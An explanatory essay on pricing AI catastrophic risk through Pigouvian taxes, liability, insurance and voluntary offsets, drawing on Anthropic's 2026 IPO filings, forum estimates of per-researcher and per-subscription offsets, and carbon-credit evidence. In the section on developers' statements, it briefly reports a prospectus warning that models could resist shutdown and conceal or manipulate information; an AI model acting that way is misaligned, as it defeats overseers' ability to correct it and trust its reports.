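# Pigouvian taxes and offsets for AI risk: how they would be priced, charged and shared out

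## What a Pigouvian tax and an offset are, and why AI risk is called an externality

A Pigouvian tax is a tax equal to the harm that one more unit of an activity does to people who have no say in it. An offset is a payment for work that reduces a harm, made by someone who wants to cancel out what they add to it. Both come from the economics of pollution. Some writers now want to apply them to the companies that build advanced AI, arguing that these companies expose everyone else to a catastrophic risk (a chance of harm too large for any firm to compensate) without paying for it.

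### A factory and its smoke

Suppose a factory has three furnaces that earn their owner $250, $150 and $60 a day. Each furnace also gives off smoke that costs the neighbours $100 a day in doctors' bills and lower house prices, and the owner pays none of that. Economists call this an externality, which is a cost or benefit that an activity's price leaves out and that falls on people other than those who decide on the activity. The extra harm from one more unit of the activity, here $100 a day per furnace, is called the marginal damage.

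| Furnaces running | Owner's profit per day | Harm to neighbours | Profit minus harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $250 | $100 | $150 |
| 2 | $400 | $200 | $200 |
| 3 | $460 | $300 | $160 |

An owner who looks only at profit runs all three furnaces, since even the third brings in $60. But the third also costs the neighbours $100, so running it leaves the town as a whole $40 worse off, and the best number to run is two.

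Suppose the government charges $100 a day per furnace. The owner's daily profit after tax is then $150 with one furnace, $200 with two and $160 with three. These figures match the last column because the owner now pays tax equal to the neighbours' loss. The owner earns the most by running two furnaces, so no official has to order the third shut. A Pigouvian tax aims for the right amount of harm, which is seldom zero, and here the neighbours still suffer $200 of damage a day. The tax money goes to the treasury unless the government decides to pass it on to them.

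The legal scholars Masur and Posner argue in *Toward a Pigouvian State* (2015) that the tax's main advantage is how little the regulator must know. An official who sets the tax needs to know only the harm, while one who sets the number of furnaces also needs to know the owner's profits. The harm alone is enough when every furnace does the same damage. But if the first did $50 of harm, the second $100 and the third $200, a flat tax of $50 would let the third run, and a flat tax of $200 would shut the second even though it was worth running. The regulator would then need a rate that rises with the harm, or a good guess at where the owner will stop. This complication matters for AI because there is no reason to expect each further step to add the same amount of risk.

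So far the owner's only choice has been whether to run each furnace. If a filter can remove one furnace's smoke for $30 a day, that $30 is the abatement cost, which is the cost of preventing or undoing a given amount of harm. Under a tax on smoke, the owner fits three filters for $90, owes no tax and runs all three furnaces at a profit of $370, and the air next door is clean. A tax on furnaces would give the owner no reason to fit filters, because a filtered furnace would be taxed as much as a dirty one. The choice of tax base, meaning what the government counts and taxes, can therefore matter as much as the rate.

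An owner who pays no tax but still wants to make up for her smoke can buy an offset. She leaves her own chimneys alone and pays $30 per furnace to filter the same amount of smoke at a factory across the road. This does the town as much good as filtering her own chimneys, provided the other factory would not have fitted the filters anyway. Economists call this condition additionality.

### Pigou's remedy and Coase's reply

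The tax is named after Arthur Pigou, a Cambridge economist. In *The Economics of Welfare* (1920), he described cases, such as factory smoke, in which the private return on an activity differs from its return to society, and suggested that the state close the gap with taxes and subsidies. Most economists came to accept the idea, but governments mostly did not. Masur and Posner found only a few isolated examples of a pure Pigouvian tax in American law, and none ordered by the Environmental Protection Agency. A Pigouvian tax on AI would therefore rely on a well-developed theory that has rarely been put into practice, at least in the United States.

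Ronald Coase made the best-known reply in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), arguing that harm is reciprocal. A factory's smoke hurts its neighbours, but stopping the smoke hurts the factory, and there would be no damage if nobody lived nearby. So the question is which harm to avoid, and a tax may not be needed if the two sides can bargain easily.

In the furnace example, if the neighbours have a right to clean air, the owner will pay them $100 or a little more for each of the first two furnaces, but not for the third, which earns only $60. If the owner has a right to emit smoke instead, the neighbours will pay between $60 and $100 to have the third furnace shut. Two furnaces run either way, and the legal right only determines who pays whom. A tax can do worse than a bargain if the neighbours could have protected themselves for less than the owner spends on cutting the smoke.

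Coase argued that one should compare workable arrangements, each with its own costs, before choosing a tax. He did not think bargaining was usually cheap, and for AI it looks hopeless. Eight billion people can't negotiate with a handful of companies, anyone who held out for more could block the deal, and people not yet born can't take part.

His other point, that holding back AI would also harm the people who would have gained from it, is stronger. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, told investors to expect leaps in curing diseases and higher productivity across the economy, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. If patients get more from a cure than they pay for it, that is an externality too, and it calls for a subsidy. The case for a tax on risk can accept this, but a government that charges for the harm and ignores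 the unpaid benefits could end up with either too little AI or too much.

### Why AI catastrophe is said to fit

AI risk is called an externality because developers collect the gains from AI but would bear only a small part of any loss.

The gains are now publicly documented. On 18 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) priced its first public sale of stock, 980 million shares at $83 each. The sale and private placements together raised more than $107 billion and valued the company at around $1.5 trillion, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). The seven founders hold about a tenth of the company, a stake worth roughly $150 billion according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*.

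Suppose a company worth $1.5 trillion does work that carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. Its shareholders' expected financial loss is 1% of that, or $15 billion. Divided among the eight billion people who face the same risk, this is less than $2 each. Hardly anyone would accept a 1% chance of death for $2, and the people facing this risk have been offered nothing.

Financial markets may not price in even the $15 billion. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that if AI kills everyone, Anthropic's stock and its bonds perform identically. An investor who fears extinction therefore gains nothing by moving from one to the other, so the fear is unlikely to affect the price of either.

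Anthropic could in principle pay for damage short of extinction, but it doubts that it could insure against the worst of it. It warns in its prospectus that no single insurer, and potentially not even the whole insurance industry, may be able to cover a catastrophic incident. The same passage, which National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* quotes at length, mentions "potentially significant uninsured losses". Anthropic would bear those losses until its money ran out, and the people harmed would bear the rest.

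Developers have some reason to be careful, because they would die in the same disaster as everyone else. But unless conscience moves them to consider the other eight billion people, each weighs only their own life, or their family's, against a very large private gain. Anthropic has tried to build some concern for others into its legal form. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that, as a public benefit corporation, the company must balance stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people materially affected by its conduct and against its stated mission of responsible development. That is more than most companies promise, but a duty to balance interests does not put a figure on the harm, and competition limits what one careful firm can do. On Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, Anthropic will not slow down on its own and wants the whole industry to slow down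 together.

Marta Khomyn, in a newspaper commentary on the share sale, describes AI safety as a public good because each laboratory bears a fraction of the damage from its errors but keeps the rewards of moving fast. She predicts that without government standards, investment in safety will lose companies money. That goes too far, since customers will pay for a model that doesn't delete their files, and a bad incident at one company could damage the reputation of the rest. Her argument is stronger for safety work whose only benefit is preventing a catastrophe. The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* reported that Anthropic told investors the returns on its safety spending are unclear, and that earlier in September it had said safety took about 6% of its AI-research computing power in a sample week in July.

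### What developers have said about the risk

Much of the case for calling AI risk an externality comes from developers' own statements. Reuters journalists read a draft of Anthropic's prospectus, the document a company must give investors before it sells them shares, and reported on it on 28 September 2026 in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026). In the draft, Anthropic warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Existential risk is the part of catastrophic risk that includes human extinction. Anthropic also warned that its models could "resist shutdown" and "conceal or manipulate information". The public version of 26 October kept the main warning but, as quoted by Boston 25 News, applied it to systems without enough safeguards and oversight, particularly if people misuse or weaponize them or let them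 act with great autonomy.

For an economist, the more important sentence in the draft is Anthropic's statement that developing highly advanced models and widening their uses "could further increase the risk that our models cause harm". This is a claim about the margin, that more activity could bring more risk. A Pigouvian tax has to be based on a claim of that kind, and a general warning that AI is dangerous would not be enough.

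Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25% (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the company, gave a probability above 10% that AI could kill humans within the next decade, Reuters reported.

Companies list risks partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits, and Jay Ritter, who studies public offerings at the University of Florida, noted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that long lists are common. But a company selling shares also has a strong reason to sound normal, and Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played the danger down. The percentages are personal guesses about the risk from AI as a whole, and none of them estimates how much one company or one more model adds. They are good evidence that people who create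 the risk take it seriously, but they don't help in setting a tax rate.

The factory comparison fits AI risk less well. A columnist in The National points out that Pigou's smoke was local and visible, so people could see which chimney it came from, measure it and eventually put a cost on the damage. An AI catastrophe has not happened, so a government could only tax expected harm, which is the added probability of a disaster multiplied by the size of the loss. If a developer's work this year raises the chance of a $1 trillion loss by one in a thousand, the expected harm is $1 billion, but that added probability is hard to estimate.

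### Four ways to make a developer pay

Proposals to charge developers tend to run together four arrangements that work quite differently.

| Arrangement | When the developer pays | What sets the sum | Who gets the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax on expected harm | While the risky work goes on | Added probability times loss | The state |
| Voluntary offset | When the developer chooses | Abatement cost | People who do safety research |
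| Liability | After a disaster, if victims win in court | The harm that occurred | The victims |
| Compulsory fee or insurance premium | In advance, as a condition of operating | Expected claims, up to the limit of cover | An insurer, or a government that takes over liability |

In theory, liability and the tax give a company the same incentive to reduce risk. A 1% chance of paying $10 billion in damages should matter to a company as much as a tax of $100 million that it is sure to pay. The equivalence fails once the damages exceed what the company owns, because the company is then judgment-proof, meaning it cannot pay the full amount a court awards.

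An opinion writer in Common Dreams argues more broadly that insurance, bonds and compensation funds all assume someone can pay for the harm afterwards, and nobody can pay for an existential one. The writer concludes that only regulation before the fact will work, namely licences, independent testing and the power to stop a project. The premise seems right, but the conclusion overlooks a tax on expected harm, which also acts before the fact and doesn't depend on a court or victim surviving.

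A compulsory premium also acts early, but it reflects only the losses that the policy covers. If a law required $10 billion of cover against a possible loss of $1 trillion, the premium would reflect about a hundredth of the harm. Insurers are also becoming less willing to cover AI. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*, by lawyers at the firm Hunton, cites a count of 2,369 exclusions for generative AI that insurers had filed for general liability policies across 49 American states by mid-2026. The lawyers expect most AI losses to be severe but not catastrophic, and a premium could be useful for those. They concede that insurance may hardly matter for losses at the scale of a civilization.

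Unlike the tax, the offset has a price that does not depend on the size of the harm. If a developer's work raises the chance of disaster by one in a thousand, adding $1 billion of expected harm, the tax is $1 billion. If safety researchers could lower the chance by the same amount for $20 million, the offset is $20 million. In this example, a charge per capabilities researcher (a person whose work makes AI systems more able) would be fifty times higher if it were based on the tax rather than the offset.

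A gap that wide should not last if the figures are right and the government credits safety work against the tax. The developer would spend the $20 million and owe no tax. Other developers would do the same, the cheap ways to reduce risk would run out, and the cost of each further reduction would rise towards the tax it saves. So a large and lasting gap suggests either that nobody is charging developers for the harm or that the estimated cost of repair is too low.

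An offset can also cost more than the tax. If cancelling the added risk cost $5 billion, a developer facing the $1 billion tax would pay it and carry on, provided the work was worth more than $1 billion to it. If nobody knows how to undo the risk, the tax can still be priced but an offset cannot. Masur and Posner note an old complaint that pollution taxes seem to let a firm keep doing harm as long as it is willing to pay. Most people can accept that when the harm is some smoke from two furnaces.

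## Pricing an offset by what it costs to undo the risk

To price an offset, someone has to estimate the cost of cancelling the risk from AI development and then divide that cost among the people who add to the risk. Two contributors to the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do as much good as they can with their money and careers, have done the full calculation. One came up with a yearly charge per AI researcher, and the other with a donation per dollar that a customer spends on a chatbot. Both results are rough guesses, and most of the uncertainty comes from estimating the cost of making AI safe.

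### A charge for each researcher

The charge per researcher comes from a short comment by a pseudonymous contributor. Tetraspace, in *All of Tetraspace's Comments + Replies*, reasoned in four steps:

1. In 2017 the careers charity 80,000 Hours estimated that $10 million of extra funding could remove 1% of the existential risk from AI.
2. Removing all of it would therefore cost $1 billion.
3. The world has 20,000 AI researchers. If they alone are responsible for the risk, each should pay $45,000 a year.
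4. A safety researcher earns about $100,000 a year, so an employer could instead hire one safety researcher for every two capabilities researchers.

The comment probably dates from the summer of 2019, because Tetraspace's next comment is a question about a forthcoming book, apparently the one MacAskill (2019) invited questions about on 14 August in *Ask Me Anything!*. Tetraspace presented the sum as back-of-the-envelope, took the inputs "literally" and left a note to look for a better starting figure.

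Dividing $1 billion among 20,000 people gives $50,000 each, not the $45,000 Tetraspace states. A headcount of 22,000 would give about $45,000, so Tetraspace may have rounded the headcount but not the result. The hiring ratio fits $50,000, since two payments of that size cover one $100,000 salary.

### Where the $10 million came from

80,000 Hours' *How and why to use your career to make artificial intelligence safer* (2016) put funding for research on the risks of superintelligent machines at "well under $10 million a year" in 2016. Tetraspace's figure almost certainly comes from a longer profile of the problem that Robert Wiblin wrote for the same charity a year later. Wiblin estimated the risk of a serious catastrophe from machine intelligence within 100 years at between 1% and 10%. He put funding at $10 million a year and thought that doubling the effort would reduce the existing risk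 by around 1%.

Together, the last two figures give $10 million for 1%, but Tetraspace's version loses two details. Wiblin's $10 million is a yearly budget, so doubling the effort takes another $10 million every year. Tetraspace wrote of "$10M of extra funding", which sounds like a single payment, and then charged researchers every year without explaining the change. The yearly charge is closer to what Wiblin meant. But Wiblin didn't say how long the higher funding would have to last. If removing 1% of the risk took ten years of double funding, it would cost $100 million in total.

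The other lost detail is that Wiblin's 1% is the effect of doubling the field's spending, so its price depends on how much the field already spends. By his figures, the field spent $3 million in 2015 and was on course to spend $9 million in 2017. If a doubling always removes 1% of the risk, removing that 1% cost $3 million in 2015 and $9 million in 2017.

This makes it risky to multiply the figure by a hundred. Wiblin estimated only the effect of one doubling. Extending that estimate to $1 billion requires a guess about how quickly the returns shrink, and the guess changes the answer greatly. The table starts from a budget of $10 million a year and adds $1 billion a year.

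| Assumption | Risk removed | Risk left |
|---|---|---|
| Each extra $10 million removes 1% of the original risk | 100% | 0% |
| Each extra $10 million removes 1% of the risk that remains | 63% | 37% |
| Each doubling of the budget removes 1% of the risk that remains | 6.5% | 93.5% |

Tetraspace's calculation relies on the first row, which is the least plausible because it implies that the hundredth $10 million does as much good as the first. Wiblin, by contrast, wrote that progress should be quick early on because the easiest discoveries were still available.

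In the second row, the cost rises without limit as the share of risk removed approaches 100%. Removing half the risk costs about $690 million a year, removing 90% costs $2.3 billion and removing 99% costs $4.6 billion. The third row follows Wiblin's wording but gives absurd results for large reductions. Halving the risk would take 69 doublings of spending, which would require more money than exists.

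The shape of the curve matters much less to a single researcher who pays alone. One person out of 20,000 is responsible for 0.005% of the risk on Tetraspace's assumptions, and cancelling that share at $10 million per 1% costs $50,000. This price would be about right for the first few buyers. But if a government charged all 20,000, the cheap ways of reducing risk would run out and $50,000 would no longer cancel each person's share. A voluntary offset for a few people and a compulsory charge on a whole profession therefore need different prices, even if both start from the same estimate.

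The 1% was also a rough estimate to begin with. It was a score of four out of eight for solvability on a rubric that 80,000 Hours used to compare problems, and Wiblin prefaced it with "we think". The charity had spoken to at least five people with relevant expertise, and Wiblin conceded elsewhere in the profile that nobody knew how fast progress could be. The estimate was therefore an informed impression of the right order of magnitude, which is good enough for telling a graduate that the field is worth considering, but not for setting a charge at $45,000 rather than $5,000 or $500,000.

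### Why the size of the risk drops out

An offset's price doesn't depend on the size of the harm, and the price of Tetraspace's offset doesn't depend on the harm's probability either. The $10 million buys a 1% cut in the risk whether the risk is 1% or 10%, so the researcher pays $50,000 in both cases.

MacAskill, a philosopher and one of the founders of effective altruism, wrote in his 2019 thread that he had once put the total existential risk this century, from all causes, at something like 20%, but now put it below 1%. If a government lowered its estimate of AI risk by the same proportion, a tax on expected harm would fall to less than a twentieth of its previous level, but Tetraspace's offset would not change.

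Pricing an offset by what it costs to undo the risk appeals to people who doubt that anyone will agree on a probability. But it still depends on an uncertain estimate, because someone must judge what fraction of an unknown risk a given amount of research removes. That may be no easier than agreeing on a probability, since nobody has ever observed the risk falling.

Tetraspace also stipulated that researchers bear the whole responsibility. If half of it belonged to investors, chipmakers and customers, the charge would be $25,000.

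### Hiring instead of paying

The hiring version of the offset looks simpler because an employer only has to count staff, but it would require 10,000 safety researchers for 20,000 capabilities researchers. Wiblin estimated that fewer than 100 people were doing safety research in 2017, and he described a surplus of funding and a shortage of people able to do the work. Each additional researcher would therefore have cost far more than $100,000. An employer who had to fill the posts anyway might have given existing staff new job titles.

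Employing a safety researcher also costs more than the salary. Tetraspace noted in another comment that charities must also pay for offices and administration. If the full cost is $200,000, the same $50,000 payments would hire one safety researcher for every four capabilities researchers, so the required ratio would weaken only because safety work had become more expensive. If the researchers' work reduces the risk, the ratio should stay at one to two and the payment should double to $100,000.

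### A donation for each dollar of subscription

*How Much Does It Cost to Offset an LLM Subscription?* (Dickens, 2025) estimates how much a customer should give to AI safety charities to make up for the harm of subscribing to a chatbot such as Claude, which runs on a large language model (LLM). Dickens assumes that a subscription does harm because the revenue helps the company build more powerful systems, which brings a dangerous AI slightly closer.

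His model follows one dollar through the company. The dollar raises the company's valuation, the higher valuation lets the company raise and spend more capital, and that extra spending is a tiny share of what all the leading AI companies spend. The customer then pays the same share of what it would cost to cancel the harm from the whole industry. As a formula:

donation per dollar = (valuation gained per dollar of revenue × share of valuation raised as capital ÷ industry spending) × cost of cancelling all the harm

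Dickens used a typical startup valuation of seven times revenue, assumed that companies raise 5% to 20% of their valuation in capital, and put industry spending in 2026 at $66 billion. On these assumptions, $1 of subscription revenue adds $7 to a company's valuation. If the company raises 10% of that, spending rises by $0.70, or about one part in 94 billion of the industry's total.

Dickens assumed that the AI safety community spends $30 million to $100 million a year and that 10 to 100 times as much would be enough to cancel the harm. That puts the cost at $0.3 billion to $10 billion a year. With a mid-range figure of $1.7 billion, the customer owes about 2 cents.

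Dickens ran the calculation in Squiggle, a programming language for estimates with uncertain inputs, and reported a mean offset of $0.87 per dollar of subscription. At that rate, a customer who pays $20 a month would give about $17 a month. But the median was $0.06.

The mean is so far above the median because a few very high results pull it up. If nine results in ten were $0.06 and the tenth was $8.16, the median would be $0.06 and the mean $0.87. Dickens's results presumably form a smoother curve, but the effect is the same. By his estimate, a subscription probably does little harm but has a small chance of doing much more.

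The inputs Dickens discusses allow a wide range of results, even excluding extreme ones. Anthropic's valuation in September 2025 was 36 times its revenue, which he mentions as a reason to think each dollar of revenue might count for much more than $7.

| Input | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Valuation gained per $1 of revenue | $7 | $36 |
| Share of valuation raised as capital | 5% | 20% |
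| Industry spending | $66 billion | $66 billion |
| Cost of cancelling all the harm | $0.3 billion | $10 billion |
| Donation per $1 of subscription | $0.0016 | $1.09 |

The high case is almost 700 times the low one. His mean of $0.87 is close to the top of this range, which suggests that some of his runs used values well outside it. This can happen because Squiggle normally treats a range such as 5% to 20% as the middle 90% of possibilities.

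A customer who wants to add no risk on average can pay less than the mean cost of her offset, as long as she accepts that she may fall well short of cancelling her harm. Suppose that cancelling all the harm costs either $1 billion or $10 billion, with equal odds, and that she causes a billionth of it. Her offset then costs either $1 or $10, so the mean is $5.50. But each dollar cancels ten times as much harm if the lower cost is the true one, so a donation of $1.82 is enough to cancel her share on average. It would cancel almost twice her share at the lower cost and a little under a fifth of it at the higher one.

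### Weak links in the subscription model

The $66 billion doesn't follow from Dickens's stated assumptions. He puts 2025 fundraising at $13 billion for Anthropic, $40 billion for OpenAI and perhaps $10 billion for xAI, or $63 billion in total. He assumes that these three companies account for half of AI spending and that the money lasts 18 months. Doubling $63 billion gives $126 billion, which over 18 months is $84 billion a year. Using $84 billion would lower the mean to about $0.68 and the median to about $0.05, a minor change next to the other uncertainties.

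Dickens's estimate also leaves out the subscription money itself, although he starts from the worry that companies spend it on more powerful AI. He counts only the capital they raise because of that revenue. If the company also spends the subscription dollar, new spending in the middle case rises from $0.70 to $1.70, and the donation more than doubles.

Renewals, however, justify a smaller offset than new subscriptions. A valuation of seven times revenue normally refers to annual revenue, so a customer who starts paying $240 a year may add $1,680 to the company's value, but she doesn't add another $1,680 by renewing. Dickens argues that an extra dollar of revenue in 2025 also counts as a dollar of growth, which is true only in the first year. He nevertheless decided to give $240 every year, a round $1 for each dollar he pays for Claude.

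The cost of cancelling the harm matters more than all of this, and Dickens writes that he has "no clue" what it is. He doubts that a hundredfold increase in spending would be enough if it all went to technical research. He thinks it probably would be if some went to policy and advocacy, or to work that prompts AI companies to spend more on safety. He also assumes that money alone can make AI safe, which he says is false but convenient for the model. If money can't solve some part of the problem, no donation cancels the whole harm, so the formula can't give an answer.

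Dickens's range nevertheless includes Tetraspace's $1 billion, and comes to between $15,000 and $500,000 for each of Tetraspace's 20,000 researchers. This is weak confirmation at best, because both multiplied the current safety budget by a round number. Tetraspace multiplied $10 million by 100, and Dickens multiplied $30 million to $100 million by 10 to 100. Neither added up the cost of the specific work that would make AI safe.

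### The same sums with later figures

Safety spending has grown greatly since 2017, though estimates differ on how much. *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, another post on the forum, puts the world total for 2024 at just over $100 million. (An OOM, or order of magnitude, is a factor of ten.) The head of Manifund, a nonprofit that funds AI safety projects, estimated in *About me and Manifund* that the world spent $100 million to $500 million on safety in 2025. Spending on frontier AI, including computing power and applications, was $100 billion to $500 billion.

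Much of the disagreement is over what to count. *Safety Spending at Scale*, a wiki page whose figures should be treated with caution, estimates safety spending in 2025 at $700 million to $1.25 billion, more than half of it from AI companies' own safety teams. Some of that money pays for training models to follow instructions, which also makes them easier to sell. If a company could count this work as an offset, it would get credit for improving its product.

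Headcounts also depend on definitions. In August 2022 80,000 Hours counted about 300 people working directly on reducing existential risk from AI, using a strict definition explained in Hilton's *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*. The 2025 budget of $100 million to $500 million would pay for 1,000 to 5,000 people at Tetraspace's figure of $100,000 each, and fewer at realistic costs. The number of capabilities researchers depends even more on the definition, which could include everyone with a machine learning doctorate or only the few thousand people who work on the largest models.

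Neither Tetraspace nor Dickens has published an update with these figures, so this is a rough reworking of their methods. If doubling the safety budget still removes 1% of the risk, that 1% now costs $100 million to $500 million a year. Multiplying by a hundred, as Tetraspace did, gives $10 billion to $50 billion.

| Capabilities researchers | Yearly charge for each |
|---|---|
| 20,000 (Tetraspace's figure) | $500,000 to $2.5 million |
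| 100,000 (for illustration) | $100,000 to $500,000 |

With 20,000 researchers, the charge is at least ten times what Tetraspace calculated, but only because the safety budget has grown, not because anyone has found that AI is ten times as dangerous. The higher charge could be right if researchers have used up the easy ideas, so that each further reduction in risk costs more. But it could be quite wrong if the field now has better tools and can get the same results for less money than it could in 2017.

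Dickens's method has the same oddity, since he also sets the cost of cancelling the harm as a multiple of the current safety budget. With the 2025 estimates, that cost is $1 billion to $50 billion, and the donation per dollar of subscription is $0.0007 to $3.60. With middling values ($7 of valuation per dollar, 10% raised as capital, $220 billion of industry spending and $7 billion to cancel the harm), the donation is about 2 cents, much as before, because the safety budget and the industry's spending have both risen and the two increases nearly cancel out in his formula.

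A charge on spending would avoid the argument about who counts as a researcher. In *How to spend 100x more on safety* (2025), a talk at The Curve conference, the head of Manifund estimated that AI spending is between 100 and 1,000 times safety spending. If making AI safe takes a hundred times the present safety budget, the offset for each dollar of AI spending is 10 cents if the ratio is 1,000 to 1 and a dollar if it is 100 to 1. Many companies could absorb a 10-cent charge, but most would change their plans if charged a dollar.

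The talk also predicts that billions of dollars in Anthropic and OpenAI shares will soon be available for safety work. If so, the budget will rise again, and any offset price based on the cost of doubling it will have to rise too.

### A third of the budget

One safety researcher for every two capabilities researchers would make safety a third of the research workforce. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, a 2024 paper in *Science* by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, applied the same fraction to spending. It called on large technology companies and public funders to put at least a third of their AI research and development budgets into safety and ethical use. The call carried considerable weight because Bengio pioneered methods behind modern AI and his co-authors included other leading computer scientists.

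They didn't derive the one-third figure from the cost of cancelling the risk. They judged that safety deserves funding comparable to capabilities, and the figure covered ethical use as well as catastrophe. As a rule for companies, it has some advantages over a calculated offset, because nobody has to estimate a probability or a cost of repair, and the payment grows automatically with the company's research. But a company could meet it with work that does little to reduce catastrophic risk, and a third might be far too much or too little to cancel the harm.

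The call was not binding, and no leading developer appears to have adopted it. As a rough comparison, Anthropic reported using 6% of its AI-research computing power for safety. Safety's share of the budget may differ, and counting salaries might raise it. If it were also 6%, Anthropic would have to make it more than five times as large to reach a third.

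## Whether paying for safety work cancels the harm

An offset works only if the payment removes as much risk as the buyer adds. Most people who have proposed offsets for AI are customers or lab employees who worry about the technology but want to keep using the product or keep their jobs. Their money funds other people's research or lobbying, which may reduce the risk by much less than they hope.

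### Matching a subscription with a donation

One early proposal, *Donation offsets for ChatGPT Plus subscriptions*, dates from 2023, when OpenAI charged $20 a month for access to GPT-4. Its author expected to spend $480 over two years and decided to give away the same amount, half to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns about existential risk from AI, and half to GovAI, which studies how to regulate AI. The author thought OpenAI was behaving recklessly, but also that the world would be worse off if people worried about AI gave up tools that helped them do research.

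The one-to-one rate was not based on a calculation. The author called it a decent point for people to converge on and doubted that estimating the harm would help much. Dickens did estimate the harm, and also ended up giving at the one-to-one rate.

Staff told the author that MIRI was not badly short of money, although it could use more. This is a problem for additionality, because if a charity already has enough for this year's plans, an extra $240 may sit in its reserves and reduce no risk until the charity spends it.

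One commenter doubted that there was any harm to offset, because steady income from customers might make OpenAI less dependent on venture capital and therefore less reckless. The commenter conceded that subscriptions probably couldn't compete with investors' money. Dickens's assumption that revenue helps a company raise more capital seems more likely, but nobody has shown how a small change in revenue affects a developer's caution.

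The author also considered a common objection from effective altruists, that someone with a fixed budget for doing good should spend it wherever it does the most good, even if that has nothing to do with the harm she causes. The author replied that a public donation shows others that the donor takes the problem seriously, which can help a group act together. That is a fair reason to donate publicly, but the donation would send much the same signal if the charity achieved nothing.

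### A tenth of a salary, or all of it

An employee of an AI company presumably adds more risk than a customer does. In 2026, a researcher who had spent five years at OpenAI posted on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers post, to suggest a pledge for safety staff at AI labs. Signers would refuse to work on capabilities and would take on a safety project only if they thought its overall effect was good. One commenter replied that employees could instead give part of their pay to safety causes to make up for the harm their work does.

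The participant who replied asked what rate would bring an employee's net effect to zero, and listed possible answers from 1% to 200% of salary. Another participant guessed about 100% on average, with wide variation. This participant thought a unit of safety work does perhaps twenty times as much good as a unit of capabilities work does harm, but that safety work is hard to buy with money. If money bought both equally well, the employee would owe only 5%. A rate of 100% therefore implies that a donated dollar buys about a twentieth as much safety work as a dollar of salary buys capabilities work. The second participant gave no evidence for either number.

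The person who proposed the donations leaned towards 10%, the share of income that members of the charity Giving What We Can promise to give. They argued that the world spends about $1,000 on capabilities for every $1 on safety, so if every employee gave 10%, the ratio would fall to 10 to 1. This assumes that companies spend all their money on pay. They spend much of it on computing power, so 10% of pay is less than 10% of their spending.

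| Share of capabilities spending that goes to pay | Ratio after everyone gives 10% | Share of pay needed to reach 10 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9.9 to 1 | 9.9% |
| 50% | 20 to 1 | 20% |
| 20% | 48 to 1 | 50% |
| 10% | 91 to 1 | 99% |

If pay is a fifth of spending, the pledge falls well short of 10 to 1, but it still multiplies safety spending by 21. That assumes every employee takes part, including those who think the risk is negligible. If only one in ten did, safety spending would triple and the ratio would be about 333 to 1.

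Shares could bring in far more than salaries. A tenth of the Anthropic founders' stake would be worth about $15 billion, or 30 times the higher estimate of the world's safety spending in 2025. But it would be a one-time gift, and safety organisations would struggle to spend it quickly without paying much more for the same work.

### What carbon credits delivered

Carbon markets have tested offsets on a much larger scale. *Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects* (Benedict Probst and colleagues, 2024) combined 14 studies of 2,346 projects with 51 studies of similar measures that earned no credits. All of the studies used experiments or rigorous comparisons with what would have happened anyway. The projects had issued credits for almost a billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, about a fifth of all credits issued by then.

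The researchers estimated that less than 16% of these credits represented real reductions.

| Type of project | Share of credits that were real reductions |
|---|---|
| Destroying HFC-23, an industrial greenhouse gas | 68% |
| Preventing deforestation | 25% |
| Destroying SF6, another industrial greenhouse gas | 16% |
| Supplying cleaner cookstoves | 11% |
| Wind power | No significant reduction |
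| Changing how existing forests are managed | No significant reduction |

Additionality is a large part of the problem. If a developer would have built a wind farm without selling carbon credits, those credits don't cancel any emissions.

If an offset delivers only 16% of what it promises, each tonne actually offset costs about six times the advertised price. *Carbon Offsetting* (2022), a philosophy paper, says an average American could offset more than 14 tonnes a year for $210. At 16% delivery, that would cost about $1,300. The buyer could also choose better projects, since researchers have measured which kinds work.

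Nobody has measured how much risk an AI safety project removes, and the effects may not show until AI systems are far more powerful. A donor can at least ask who would have paid for the work otherwise. If the research also makes a chatbot easier to sell, her donation probably replaces money a company would have spent. Theoretical work that matters only for much more powerful systems has fewer commercial backers, so a donation is more likely to fund research that wouldn't otherwise happen. However, it's harder to tell whether that research is any good.

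Donors may also claim too much of the credit. *Offsetting is more expensive than it's assumed* makes this point about Proposition 12, a California ballot measure on the treatment of farm animals. Many who voted for it eat the products it made more expensive, so they bear part of its cost. The author is uneasy about giving campaign donors vastly more credit than these voters. In AI safety, a researcher may accept lower pay, a donor may cover the remaining cost, and a developer may use computing power to apply the result. If each claims the whole reduction in risk as an offset, the same reduction will be counted three times.

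Weak offsets can increase total harm if they make buyers less careful. Psychologists use the term moral licensing for the way someone who has done a good deed feels freer to do harm afterwards. Suppose a customer's chatbot use causes 100 units of harm, and her offset cancels 16% of it, leaving 84. If buying the offset leads her to use the chatbot 20% more, she causes 120 units. The offset cancels 16% of that, or about 19 units, leaving about 101, slightly more than if she had not bought offsets at all. An offset that cancelled all the harm from her use would also cancel the harm from the extra use.

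### Whether the money goes to the right work

In the LessWrong discussion, a critic argued that safety staff at AI companies who donate to AI safety are compounding their own mistake. These staff believe their work makes AI less dangerous. If they're wrong, their jobs do harm, and their donations pay other people to do more of the same. The critic thought an offset should instead fund work that specifically hedges against the donor's own harm.

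A donor can guard against being wrong by funding people who disagree with her. The ChatGPT proposal chose MIRI partly because it pressed companies to be less reckless, and GovAI because regulation might provide more time. Donations to both would still be useful if paying OpenAI was a mistake. A safety researcher at a laboratory could similarly fund groups that want to slow her employer down, although she might find it hard to pay for lobbying that could end her own project.

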